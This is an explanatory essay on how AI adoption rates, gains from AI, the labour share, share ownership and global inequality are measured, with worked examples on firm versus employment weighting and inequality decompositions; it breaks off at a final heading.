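The 78 percent figure comes from a monthly online panel of senior executives, whom the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta recruits by telephone and does not pay. According to the Atlanta Fed's *Survey of Business Uncertainty* page, the panel covers every sector except agriculture and government.

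| | Census survey of businesses | Survey of workers | Atlanta survey of executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Anyone the business chooses | Individual adults | Mostly chief executives, finance chiefs and other senior managers |
| Responses | About 20,000 every two weeks | 5,000 to 6,000 a quarter | 1,032 in November 2025 |
| Question | Did the business use AI in any business function in the last two weeks? | "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" | Which of seven kinds of AI technology does the firm use? |
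| Weight | One per firm | One per worker | One per employee |
| Result in late 2025 | 18% | 41% | 78% |

### What weighting by employment does

A firm-weighted rate is the percentage of firms that do something, with each firm counting once. An employment-weighted rate is the percentage of workers employed at those firms. A simple formula connects the two:

employment-weighted rate − firm-weighted rate = (covariance of adoption and firm size) / (mean firm size)

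Adoption is 1 for a firm that uses AI and 0 for one that doesn't. The covariance of adoption and firm size is the average, over all firms, of (adoption − average adoption) × (firm size − average firm size). It is positive if larger firms are more likely to use AI.

The formula follows from the definitions. If firm i has nᵢ employees and adoption aᵢ, the employment-weighted rate is the sum of nᵢaᵢ divided by the sum of nᵢ, which equals the mean of nᵢaᵢ divided by the mean of nᵢ. Subtracting the mean of aᵢ leaves

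(mean of nᵢaᵢ − mean of nᵢ × mean of aᵢ) / (mean of nᵢ)

and the top line is the covariance.

The invented economy of ten adults had one firm with eight employees and two firms with one each, and only the large firm used AI. The adoption rate is 33 percent when weighted by firm and 80 percent when weighted by employment. Dividing the covariance between firm size and AI use (1.56) by mean firm size (3.33) gives 0.47, which matches the gap of 47 percentage points.

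Real firms differ in size far more than these three. Allen reports that 95 percent of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, while the 0.9 percent with at least 250 employ more than half of the workforce. The next table combines Allen's size distribution with illustrative adoption rates.

| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Adoption rate | Points added to firm-weighted rate | Points added to employment-weighted rate |
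|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95.0% | 26.6% | 17% | 16.15 | 4.52 |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 25% | 0.65 | 1.90 |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 32% | 0.48 | 3.10 |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 37% | 0.33 | 20.79 |
| All firms | 100% | 100% | | 17.6 | 30.3 |

The same adoption rates average about 18 percent when weighted by firms and 30 percent when weighted by workers. Firms with at least 250 employees account for two-thirds of the worker-weighted rate, but if they all stopped using AI, the firm-weighted rate would fall by only a third of a percentage point.

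The rates for the two larger classes match those in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which covers December 2025 to May 2026. The other two rates are assumptions, though the 17 percent is consistent with the bureau's finding that under 20 percent of firms with four or fewer employees used AI.

The match is worse for the winter. Willison's (2026) chart of the bureau's data, in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, shows that only around 30 percent of the largest firms used AI in early 2026. Changing the bottom row from 37 to 30 percent lowers the employment-weighted rate to about 26 percent. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that the bureau's own figure for November 2025 to January 2026 is 32 percent.

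This is probably because the top size class includes both firms with 300 employees and firms with 300,000. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50 to 60 percent used AI. If adoption keeps rising with size within the top class, the average firm there is less likely to use AI than the average worker's employer. An analyst working only from published size classes will then underestimate the employment-weighted rate.

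Weighting mattered just as much before chatbots. *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a 2018 Census Bureau survey of 850,000 firms, which asked about five technologies, including machine learning and voice recognition. Fewer than 6 percent of firms used any of them, but the employment-weighted rate was just over 18 percent. Comparing that employment-weighted rate with the 18 percent of firms using AI in late 2025 would wrongly suggest that AI had not spread in seven years.

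### Why weighting doesn't explain the gap

The Census Bureau's 32 percent and the Atlanta Fed's 78 percent are both weighted by employment to estimate the share of people who work at firms that use AI. Weighting raises the Census figure from 18 to 32 percent, which accounts for 14 of the 60 points between the lowest and highest figures. It has a smaller effect in the Atlanta Fed's survey of executives. Allen notes that 69.4 percent of the firms in that survey used AI when each counted once, so weighting adds less than 9 points.

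Large firms also make up a far larger share of the Atlanta sample than of all US firms. Only 38.2 percent of firms in the sample have fewer than 50 employees, compared with 95 percent of all US firms. If firms of each size had used AI at the illustrative rates in the table above, and each firm counted once, the sample's rate would have been about 27 percent, but the actual figure was 69.4 percent. At those rates, even a sample made up entirely of firms with 250 or more employees would have reached only 37 percent.

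Allen gives more weight to size. Allen calls differences in sampling distributions and units of analysis the likely biggest driver of the variation, and says the mix of firm sizes probably accounts for a considerable share of the gap between the two business surveys. But Allen's comparison of the published figures leaves out an employment-weighted rate from the Census survey. With that rate included, most of the gap must have come from something that made similar-sized firms answer differently. Size could still be the largest single cause, but only if no other cause accounted for more than 14 of the remaining 46 points.

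Allen's case is stronger for the smaller gap between workers and executives. In the Atlanta survey, 54 percent of workers were at firms that used large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In the survey of workers, 41 percent used generative AI themselves. One would expect the first figure to be higher, because a firm can use a chatbot without every employee using it.

### How the question and the respondent change the answer

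In November 2025, the Census Bureau changed its survey question about AI use, which came close to testing the effect of wording. The old question asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services", which could exclude a bakery that used a chatbot to write advertisements. The new one asked about AI "in any of its business functions". Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, reports that the national rate was 10 percent in September under the old question and 17.3 percent in November under the new one.

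Little of that rise can be growth in AI use, because the rate had increased by only 3.9 points in the year to September. By Allen's calculation, the change raised the rate by 47 percent in professional services and by 159 percent in manufacturing. An analyst who joined the two series would wrongly conclude that manufacturers had more than doubled their use of AI in a couple of months.

Even the new question is narrower than the one the executives answered. They saw a list that included robotics, autonomous vehicles and data processing with machine learning, and choosing any item made the firm an AI user. A factory with a robot arm could count even if nobody there had ever used a chatbot. A list may also remind people of uses they wouldn't think of when answering a yes-or-no question. Counting only large language models reduces the Atlanta figure from 78 to 54 percent, still well above the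 Census Bureau's 32 percent for AI of any kind.

Measured AI use also depends on who answers the survey. An early version of *Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), suggests that respondents to the Census survey are typically not executives and may not know whether their firm uses AI. But most respondents who don't know can say so, and Allen puts the share who did at 10 to 11 percent. If all those firms used AI, the rate would rise only from 18 to about 29 percent. Uninformed respondents could explain a larger difference only if many of them answered "no" without realising they were wrong.

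Allen suggests that executives may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency, which could make their answers inaccurate. Nobody has asked an executive and a more junior respondent the same question at each of a large number of firms, which would show how much of the gap depends on who answers.

The survey of workers gives another reason to think that the Census survey misses some AI use. Anyone who uses generative AI at work has an employer where at least one person uses it, so the percentage of workers at such employers should be at least as high as the percentage who use it themselves. Yet the Census Bureau's employment-weighted rate is 32 percent, while 41 percent of workers say they use generative AI.

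Part of the difference could come from coverage, since the workers include government employees. But the Census Bureau also asked businesses whether their workers used AI in work-related tasks, and 23 percent said yes, while 18 percent reported using AI in a business function. So in at least 5 percent of firms, employees used AI although the firm reported no use in a business function. Other firms used AI in a business function but reported no use by workers, for example because software handled a process by itself.

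Weighting by employment raises the 23 percent to 41 percent, which matches the figure from the survey of workers only by coincidence. The weighted figure is the percentage of people who work at a firm where some employees use AI, while the workers' figure is the percentage who use it themselves. For both to be right, almost everyone at those firms would have to use AI, and nobody elsewhere. It is more likely that businesses underreport their employees' use of AI.

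If the surveys of workers and executives are both roughly right, between 41 and 78 percent of US workers had an employer where someone used AI in late 2025. This range is wide but easier to defend than any single figure.

### "69 percent of firms" in four countries

The Atlanta survey is also the American part of *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), the four-country study of nearly 6,000 executives that Brookings cited. Central banks ran the surveys in the United States, Britain and Germany, and Macquarie University ran the Australian one, all between November 2025 and January 2026. *Firm Data on AI* reports that 69 percent of firms use AI, ranging from 59 percent in Australia to 78 percent in the United States.

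Yotzov and colleagues describe the American figure, 78 percent, as a percentage of firms, as does the summary in the NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026). Allen describes it as employment-weighted and gives 69.4 percent for firms counted equally. Readers can easily confuse that 69.4 percent with the four-country average of 69 percent.

The four-country figure weights each country by the number of firms that answered. The United States supplied about 1,000 responses and Germany about 2,500, so German firms have more influence on the average even though the American economy is much larger. The surveys also have different minimum firm sizes, ten employees in Britain and one in Germany. If each firm counts once, leaving out the smallest will tend to raise the British rate, and Britain's lead over Germany (71 to 65 percent) is small enough for this to matter.

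Even specialists can compare figures that are weighted differently. To show how much survey design matters, Yotzov and colleagues, in the early version of their paper, contrast an estimate of 88 percent from the consulting firm McKinsey with one of around 9 percent from the Census survey, an almost tenfold difference. But the 9 percent is weighted by employment and dates from early 2024, while the 88 percent counts organisations in 2025. When each firm counts once, the Census figure is 5.4 percent for early 2024 and about 18 percent for December 2025. The two surveys therefore differ by a factor of about five when the year and weighting are the same.

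### The figures for 2026

The Census Bureau's rate has risen by about seven points since the question changed, from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tabulates the bureau's results. The bureau then changed the question again, following an executive order, and now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", explaining that this was formerly called AI. The rate was 24.2 percent in the first survey with the new wording and 25.0 percent in the second, so the new name seems to have made little difference so far.

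| What counts as one | Measure | Late 2025 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | Used AI in any business function | 17.3% (November) | 25.0% (November 2026, new wording) |
| Worker | Uses generative AI for their job | 40.7% (November) | 45.2% (May 2026) |

Between November 2025 and May 2026, the rate for workers rose by 4.5 percentage points (11 percent) and the rate for firms rose by 3.3 points (19 percent), so firms had the smaller absolute increase but the larger relative one.

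Willison's chart gives rates by firm size up to early October 2026, so the size-class calculation can be repeated. Averaged over six surveys, the rates were 40.7 percent for firms with at least 250 employees, 33.5 percent for those with 100 to 249, 27.9 percent for those with 50 to 99, and 21 to 24 percent in the four smaller classes. If the distribution of firm sizes hasn't changed, these rates imply that about 23 percent of firms used AI and that they employed about 34 percent of workers. The first result agrees with the average of the bureau's national rates over the same surveys. The second is probably too low, because the calculation again treats all firms in the top class as equally likely to use AI.

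The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports a much higher figure, with more than half of businesses paying for an AI product or service in September 2026. The data are from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and payment software, so they describe its customers, who may not resemble American businesses in general. The figure also measures payment rather than use, so it would exclude a firm whose employees all use free chatbots and include one that pays for a subscription nobody opens.

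### Why adoption by an employer doesn't show a gain to its workers

As in the invented economy, an employment-weighted rate can be much higher than the percentage of workers who benefit from AI. If a company has 1,000 employees and only its ten-person marketing team uses a chatbot, the rate counts all 1,000.

Such limited use is common. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often in sales and marketing. Individual use is often light too. Of the 41 percent of workers who used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, fewer than a third had used it every day in the previous week.

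A person's occupation also does not determine whether they use AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, Equitable Growth, 2026) reports that only 40 percent of occupations have at least half of their workers using it. It also finds that people with at least six months' experience use AI for more of their tasks. Any gains within a firm may therefore go mainly to people who started early, and a survey of employers would not show this.

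Using AI may not make a firm more productive, either. Most executives in the four-country study reported no effect, and the average estimated gain in sales per employee over three years was only 0.29 percent. Any gain may go to customers or owners instead of workers.

AI can also put people out of work, and an employment-weighted rate can then move in a misleading direction. Suppose a firm with 600 employees uses AI and one with 400 doesn't, so 60 percent of workers are at a firm that uses AI. The first firm then replaces 200 people with AI, and they don't find other work. The rate falls to 50 percent, because 400 of the 800 people still employed are at that firm. But AI has affected more people than before, and the rate leaves out the 200 who lost the most.

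So far, few firms report such cuts. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives the results of a Census Bureau question on how AI had affected each business's total employment over six months. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 2.3 percent reported an increase, 2.0 percent a decrease and 95.7 percent no change. These are percentages of firms, not jobs, so a company that cut 5,000 people counts the same as a shop that let one person go. Tabarrok notes that the answers were similar across firm sizes, so the average is less likely to hide widespread cuts at large employers. But the answers don't show how many jobs each firm added or removed.

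How firms use AI may matter more than whether they use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that firms were more likely to report job cuts if they used AI in more business functions or had invested more in changing their operations around it. After accounting for those two factors, workers' use of AI in their own tasks had no significant link to job cuts. These are correlations, and firms already planning to shrink may be more likely to reorganise around AI. Still, a single adoption rate combines uses of AI that could affect workers in opposite ways.

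Workers and executives in the United States also disagree about how AI will affect employment. Executives expect it to reduce employment at their firms by 1.2 percent over three years, while employees expect an increase of 0.5 percent. A sample of workers represents large employers in proportion to their staff, but an average of firms may not. Weighting the executives' answers by employment would probably widen the gap, because executives at large firms expect deeper cuts.

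To find out whether workers have gained, an analyst needs records that link people to their employers. The analyst can then follow everyone who worked at a firm shortly before it adopted AI, including those who have since left, and compare them with similar people at firms that had not adopted it.

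## Trace company gains to the people who receive them

A fifth of companies take 74 percent of the returns from AI, according to *Want ROI from AI?* (2026), a study by the accounting and consulting firm PwC. That finding doesn't show which people gain. Those companies could belong to a few founders or to millions of savers, and could have passed much of the gain on to their staff or customers.

### What the PwC figure measures

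PwC surveyed senior executives at 1,217 companies in October and November 2025. Of these, 91 percent were publicly listed and 76 percent had at least $1 billion in revenue, so the leaders are a fifth of a group of mostly very large firms. PwC scored each company on the proportion of its revenue and cost savings that came from AI, compared with the median for its sector.

A gain that is large relative to a company's revenue can still be small in dollars. A company that gains 20 percent on $1 billion in revenue makes $200 million. One that gains 2 percent on $100 billion makes $2 billion, ten times as much, but gets a lower score. PwC doesn't mention weighting companies by size, so its 74 percent is probably not a share of dollars gained.

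Measuring from the median also exaggerates the gaps. In a second comparison, PwC ranked companies by "AI fitness", an index of how they use and manage AI. The average scores of the five groups, from least to most fit, were −2.6, 0.3, 4.6, 6.4 and 15.7 percentage points relative to the median. PwC concluded that the fittest companies do 7.2 times as well as the rest, whose average is 2.2. But if the median company gained 10 points from AI, the fittest group gained 25.7 points, only 2.1 times the average of 12.2 for the rest, and its share of the total falls from 64 to 35 percent. The 74 percent figure comes from ranking companies by their returns instead of their fitness, but it has the same problem if PwC calculated it from median-adjusted scores.

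Even a perfect measure of each company's gain would leave several things to find out.

| Possible recipient | What the analyst needs to know |
|---|---|
| Employees | Whose pay rose, and who lost their job |
| Customers | Whether prices fell or quality improved, and who buys the product |
| Governments | How much of the extra profit went in tax |
| Shareholders | Which households own the shares, including through investment funds |
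| Pension funds | Whether savers or the employer gain when the fund's shares rise |
| Foreign holders | How much of the profit goes abroad |

Suppose a leading company gains $100 million from AI. It spends $20 million on raises and $30 million on price cuts, and pays a fifth of the remaining $50 million in tax. Of the $40 million left for shareholders, foreign investors and pension funds each have a claim on $10 million and US households on $20 million. If the richest 1 percent of households own half of the households' shares, they receive $10 million, or a tenth of the original gain. Without the raises and price cuts, they would receive $20 million.

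The companies that PwC classes as leaders may differ widely in how they treat their staff. Of these companies, 48 percent expect AI to reduce their headcount by at least 5 percent, while 49 percent expect little change or an increase.

### How the labour share can fall while most firms' shares don't

The labour share is the part of income that goes to workers as pay and benefits rather than to the owners of capital. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) uses census records of individual firms to examine why this share fell in the United States. It argues that business moved to "superstar" firms, which are highly productive and pay a relatively small part of their income to workers.

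A two-firm example shows how this works. Value added is what a firm earns from sales after paying for materials and other supplies.

| | Ordinary firm | Superstar firm | Both firms combined | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value added before | $100 million | $100 million | $200 million | |
| Labour share before | 70% | 40% | 55% | 55% |
| Value added after | $100 million | $300 million | $400 million | |
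| Labour share after | 72% | 42% | 49.5% | 57% |

Each firm pays its workers a larger share than before, yet the combined labour share falls by 5.5 percentage points because the superstar firm now produces three-quarters of the value added. The combined wage bill still rises, from $110 million to $198 million, but the income left for owners and other uses rises faster, from $90 million to $202 million.

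Autor and colleagues separate the two effects with a formula much like the one that connects firm-weighted and employment-weighted adoption rates:

combined labour share = S̄ + sum of (ωᵢ − ω̄)(Sᵢ − S̄)

Here Sᵢ is firm i's labour share, ωᵢ is the firm's share of total value added, and bars mark simple averages across firms. In the example, S̄ rises by 2 points and the second term falls from 0 to −7.5 points.

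In US manufacturing, the share of value added going to pay and benefits fell by 18.5 percentage points between 1982 and 2012, but the simple average share among surviving firms fell by only 0.2 points. Almost the whole decline came from changes in the relative size of surviving firms, while the effects of firms closing and opening roughly cancelled out. Without benefits, the fall in the simple average accounts for 2.9 points of a 16.1-point decline.

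Outside manufacturing, Autor and colleagues could measure payroll only as a share of sales. The simple average rose in all five of the other sectors they studied, including retail and finance. (In finance and services the combined ratio rose too, so the pattern of a falling total and a rising average isn't universal.)

A simple average counts each firm once, so it does not show that the typical worker's employer hardly changed. When Autor and colleagues used methods that give more weight to large firms, declines inside firms explained more of the fall in the labour share, and these declines were mainly at the largest firms. The labour share can therefore hold steady at the typical firm while falling at the firms where many people work.

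Employment is not always a good measure of a firm's importance either. Labour shares fell most in industries where a few firms came to dominate sales. Autor and colleagues found no such link in manufacturing when they measured dominance by employment, because some superstar firms sell a great deal with few workers. An AI company with huge profits and a small staff would have little weight in employment-weighted data.

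### The labour share in 2026

US employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026). Their share for the full year is on course to be below half for the first time since records began in 1929.

AI can't explain most of the long decline in the labour share, which began decades before chatbots. Its recent contribution is unknown, but a rough calculation suggests that productivity gains at ordinary firms have added little. In the four-country study of executives, the estimated gain in sales per employee from AI averaged 0.29 percent over three years. If owners had kept the whole gain, a labour share of 50 percent would have fallen to about 49.9 percent.

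That calculation gives little weight to the few companies that sell AI models, chips and computing power, whose profits may have grown much more. The AI build-out can also lower the labour share without making any owner richer. Gross domestic income includes depreciation, an allowance for equipment wearing out, and data centres full of chips that soon need replacing increase that allowance.

Researchers could measure AI's effect by applying the method of Autor and colleagues to three groups: companies that sell AI, companies that use it and all other companies. A falling labour share inside the companies that use AI would suggest that it is replacing workers or holding down their pay. If the overall labour share fell because AI suppliers grew, workers elsewhere might have lost nothing.

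### Pay gaps between firms

For pay, unlike the labour share, firms turned out to be very informative. Song, Price and colleagues (2019), in *Firming Up Inequality*, used wage records that US employers send to the government, which identify both the worker and the employer. They divided inequality in annual earnings into two parts:

total variance = variance of firms' average pay + average variance within firms

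Both parts use the logarithm of earnings, and larger firms count for more. In a 2016 draft, the total rose by 19 log points (0.19) between 1981 and 2013, with 13 from growing gaps between firms and 6 from growing gaps within them. The published version also attributes two-thirds of the rise to gaps between firms, but a 2015 draft attributed virtually all of it to them, so the share someone quotes depends on the version they used.

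How much of the rise in pay inequality occurs within firms depends on their size. According to a 2018 version of *Firming Up Inequality*, gaps between firms explain 84 percent of the rise among employers with fewer than 10,000 workers. At larger employers, 42 percent of the rise occurred within firms. The 2016 draft reports that median pay at these very large firms fell by an average of 7 percent after inflation, while the pay of the best-paid employee rose by 137 percent.

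The pay gap between firms can grow even if successful firms don't start paying more for the same work. Suppose two firms each employ a programmer on $100,000 and a cleaner on $30,000. They reorganise so that one employs both programmers and the other both cleaners. Nobody's pay has changed, but all the pay inequality that was within firms is now between them.

Much of the change in the United States was of this kind, as well-paid workers increasingly joined high-paying firms and similar workers increasingly worked together. After accounting for who worked where, Song and colleagues found no increase in the differences between what firms pay comparable workers. If PwC's leading companies have higher average pay than others, the reason may be that they employ more specialists. An analyst would need to follow individual workers to see whether AI had raised anyone's pay.

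These results are also weak evidence about household income. The wage records leave out dividends, rent and profits from self-employment, and don't link workers to their partners. If highly paid workers at different firms marry each other, inequality between households can grow without any change in pay between or within firms. The main sample in the 2016 draft is also limited to people aged 20 to 60 at firms with at least 20 employees, and excludes government and education.

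### Which households own the shares

Analysts who trace profits to US households usually start with the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts*, which combine national totals with a survey of household finances. The Motley Fool, an investment website, reports from these accounts that the richest 1 percent of households by wealth held 50 percent of corporate shares and mutual funds in the first quarter of 2026, worth about $27.6 trillion. The richest 10 percent held 87 percent. The bottom half held 1.1 percent, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026).

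If all share prices rise by the same percentage, the average household in the top 1 percent gains more than 2,000 times as many dollars as the average household in the bottom half. Yet Axios' *A record share of U.S. households now own stocks* (2023) reports that 58 percent of households owned stock in 2022, directly or through funds and other accounts. So a rise in share prices can benefit most households, but by very different amounts.

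Ownership is also very uneven within the top 1 percent. The richest 0.1 percent of households held $13.3 trillion of the shares and funds (Federal Reserve, *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%*, 2026), nearly half of what the whole top 1 percent held. *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the total wealth of the top 0.1 percent has more than doubled since 2019, while that of the rest of the top 1 percent grew 68 percent. These figures compare ranks, so they include people who entered the top group because their shares rose.

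The figures for shares and mutual funds leave out most retirement savings, which the Federal Reserve counts separately. In a defined contribution plan, such as a 401(k), the saver owns an account and gains when its investments rise. In a defined benefit plan, the employer promises a set pension, so higher share prices first help whoever has to fund it. A teachers' pension fund can therefore make a large profit on AI shares without any teacher receiving a bigger pension.

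Defined contribution savings and defined benefit pensions are both less concentrated than other shareholdings. Households from the 99th to the 99.9th percentile held about 26 percent of shares and mutual funds in early 2026. They held 10.6 percent of defined contribution savings, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the 99th to 99.9th* (2026), and 5.0 percent of defined benefit pensions, according to the matching series (2026). Leaving out retirement accounts therefore makes the gains from share prices look more concentrated than they are.

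The accounts are weaker evidence on who owns AI companies in particular. The latest household survey they use is from 2022, and the Federal Reserve extrapolates the distribution for later quarters. If AI shares belong to an unusual group, such as young engineers or a few venture capital investors, the accounts may assign much of the gain on those shares to the wrong households.

### When a gain counts as income

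Rising share prices appear in wealth data almost at once. In the second quarter of 2026, the value of shares that US households held directly and indirectly rose by $10.7 trillion, as Megaw (2026) reports in *Oregon’s Top 1% Take 58% of Capital Gains*. None of that rise is income in the national accounts, and it becomes income on a tax return only when someone sells the shares.

Statisticians have two main ways to include company owners' gains in income. They can count realised capital gains, which are the profits owners make when they sell shares, or retained earnings, which are the profits a company keeps each year instead of paying out.

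Suppose investors expect AI to make a company more profitable, and the value of one owner's stake rises by $50 million. A year later, the owner's share of the company's profit is $10 million, as investors expected, and the company keeps it. The owner sells the stake in the third year.

| Year | Event | Increase in wealth | Income with retained earnings | Income with realised gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
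| 1 | Stake rises in value | $50 million | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | Company keeps its profit | $0 | $10 million | $0 |
| 3 | Owner sells | $0 | $0 | $50 million |

An analyst who added retained earnings to realised gains would count some profit twice. If the owner never sells, the realised-gains method misses the gain, and US tax law generally lets heirs treat the value at death as their purchase price.

Realised gains also vary widely from year to year, so one large sale can put a person in the top 1 percent for a single year. In Auten and Splinter's comparison for 2014, the choice between the two methods accounts for almost 2 percentage points of the difference between their top 1 percent share and the Congressional Budget Office's. The choice could make a larger difference for AI, because investors are paying for profits that may be many years away.

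### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, sold shares to the public for the first time on November 19, 2026. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that the company offered 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion. The share price rose 17 percent on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

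Based on these figures, the offering covered only about 5 percent of the company. Anthropic's value rose by about $250 billion that day, but people who bought in the offering gained only about $14 billion. The rest went to existing holders, such as founders, employees and early investors. Some of those investors were companies, including Amazon and Google, so tracing their gains to people means finding out who owns shares in those companies.

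The measured gain also depends on the date. Terrats (2026) reports in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* that the shares fell below the offer price within a week, but Fortune (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, put them about 45 percent above it, at about $120 a share, by December 4.

The table follows four hypothetical people with 1,000 shares each, valued at $120 and before tax. The employee received the shares as pay.

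| Holder | Total gain | Recorded as pay | Recorded as a realised gain | Visible only in wealth data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee whose shares vested at $83, and who keeps them | $120,000 | $83,000 | $0 | $37,000 |
| Early investor who paid $5 and keeps the shares | $115,000 | $0 | $0 | $115,000 |
| Early investor who paid $5 and sells | $115,000 | $0 | $115,000 | $0 |
| Retirement saver whose fund paid $83 and keeps the shares | $37,000 | $0 | $0 | $37,000 |

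The first row follows from US tax rules. Song and colleagues explain that wage records include restricted stock when it vests (when the employee gains full ownership) and stock options when the employee exercises them. A rise in an AI company's share price can therefore show up as higher pay and greater earnings inequality, even though the rise came from investors' expectations.

The retained-earnings method would leave out the seller's $115,000 and instead count each shareholder's part of any profit the company kept while they owned the shares. The employee's $83,000 would still count as pay.

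The gains will also appear in the data at different times. The Federal Reserve's accounts cover private corporations as well as listed ones, so they may have included some of Anthropic's value before the offering. Early holders usually agree not to sell for several months after a company goes public. If they sell in 2027, their gains will appear on the tax returns they file in 2028. An analyst who looks only at income for 2026 would therefore miss most of what early investors gained. Adding the 2026 rise in wealth to the later capital gains would count the same money twice.

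## Choose how countries are counted

AI companies have customers, employees and shareholders in many countries, so a study of who gains from AI sometimes has to cover more than one country. An analyst comparing countries must decide how to weight them. China, for example, has about 2,000 times as many people as Luxembourg. The analyst can count the two equally or weight them by population, and the choice can determine whether global inequality appears to be rising or falling.

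### Three ways to count the world

Researchers usually follow the economist Branko Milanovic's three definitions of inequality, which he explains in *Globalization and Inequality*. Concept 1 compares countries' average incomes and counts each country once, as in a UN General Assembly vote. Concept 2 weights those averages by population. Concept 3 uses each person's own income and counts every person once.

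A hypothetical world has four countries. P has ten residents who each earn 10, and Q has one who earns 40. R and S have one resident each, who earns 5. AI then raises average income by 10 in both P and Q and changes nothing in R and S. The table gives the Gini coefficient, first if P's residents share their country's gain equally and then if one of them gets all of it.

| What the analyst counts | Before | After, if P's residents share the gain | After, if one resident of P gets it all |
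|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1: countries, each once | 0.458 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Concept 2: countries, by population | 0.241 | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| Concept 3: persons, with their own incomes | 0.241 | 0.204 | 0.506 |

Inequality rises under Concept 1 because half of the countries got nothing. It falls under Concept 2 because ten of the thirteen people live in P, where average income has risen from slightly below the world average to equal it. Each concept gives the last two columns the same value. If one resident of P takes the whole gain, inequality between persons more than doubles, but the population-weighted measure still falls.

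Moving from Concept 1 to Concept 2 changes only the weight given to each country. Moving to Concept 3 should change only the income assigned to each person, but in published figures it often changes the definition of income too. Milanovic explains that the first two concepts usually rely on national accounts and the third on household surveys. Surveys measure income after tax, leave out public health care and education, and miss much of the property income of the rich. Part of the difference between published Concept 2 and Concept 3 figures can therefore come from the change in data source.

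(Even Concept 3 usually assigns every member of a household the same income, so it misses unequal division within the home.)

### Splitting inequality into two parts

An analyst may want to know how much of the world's inequality lies between countries and how much lies within them. The mean log deviation, another measure of inequality, answers this exactly. For N people with incomes yᵢ and an average income of μ, it is

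L = (sum of log(μ / yᵢ) over all people) / N

It is 0 when everyone has the same income and has no upper limit. For a person in country c, where average income is μ_c, the term in the sum splits in two:

log(μ / yᵢ) = log(μ / μ_c) + log(μ_c / yᵢ)

The first piece compares the country with the world, and the second compares the person with their country. Averaging over everyone gives

L = sum of s_c × log(μ / μ_c) + sum of s_c × L_c

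where s_c is the country's share of world population and L_c is the mean log deviation among its own residents. The first sum is inequality between countries, with each weighted by population, and the second is inequality within them.

If one resident of P takes the whole gain in the four-country world, between-country inequality is 0.143 and within-country inequality is 0.349, for a total of 0.492. About 71 percent of inequality is then within P, whereas all of it was between countries before AI arrived.

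The Gini coefficient doesn't split fully into between-country and within-country parts. Of the 0.506 in the table, 0.204 comes from differences between country averages and 0.266 from inequality within P. The other 0.036 arises because P's richest resident now earns more than Q's resident, although P is poorer on average. Milanovic and other researchers call this kind of remainder the overlap.

The two measures can also differ on whether inequality fell. If P's residents share their gain, the Gini coefficient drops from 0.241 to 0.204, but the mean log deviation stays at 0.143. The mean log deviation gives more weight to the lowest incomes, and the residents of R and S have fallen from 43 percent of the world average to 25 percent. The mean log deviation is also undefined when any income is zero, which is a problem for studies of people who have lost all their pay.

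### Was world inequality rising or falling?

Economists argued about this for years, and much of the disagreement arose because they weighted countries differently. In *Globalization and Inequality*, Milanovic shows that Concept 1 inequality rose from about 1978 to 2000, as many poor and middle-income countries fell further behind rich ones, while Concept 2 inequality fell. Critics of globalisation could therefore correctly say that inequality had risen, and its defenders could correctly say that it had fallen.

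China accounts for most of the difference. In 1978 it was very poor and held about a fifth of the world's people, and it then grew extremely fast. When Milanovic leaves China out, Concept 2 inequality is stable or rising. India later had a similar effect.

Concept 3 was harder to measure, because many countries had no usable household surveys before the 1980s. The first three estimates rose from 1988 to 1993, then fell by a smaller amount by 1998. In *Global Income Inequality in Numbers* (2013), Milanovic reported that the global Gini coefficient fell by 1.4 percentage points between 2002 and 2008, to about 0.70, but warned that the drop might not last.

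It lasted at least another decade. *The three eras of global inequality, 1820–2020* (Milanovic 2024) puts the coefficient at about 0.60 in 2018. In Milanovic's comparison of recent work, every estimate of the trend since the turn of the century shows a decline, ranging from 4 to 10 points. The estimates differ partly because they cover different years and define income differently. One team that found a 5-point fall used income before tax, and the researcher who found a 10-point fall took countries' average incomes from national accounts instead of surveys.

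Measured inequality also depends on how incomes are converted to a common currency. Most estimates use purchasing power parity, which adjusts for a dollar buying more in poor countries. Using market exchange rates instead raises the global Gini coefficient by about 10 points, even when the unit of analysis stays the same.

The decline may now be over. In Milanovic's figures, Concept 2 inequality stopped falling after 2018 and rose slightly in 2020, when the pandemic shrank the economies of India and many African countries. China is now rich enough that its growth no longer reduces inequality much and may soon increase it. If AI speeds up growth in China, it could therefore raise world inequality, whereas the same growth in 1990 would have lowered it. Faster growth in India or in the large African countries would still reduce inequality.

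### The elephant chart

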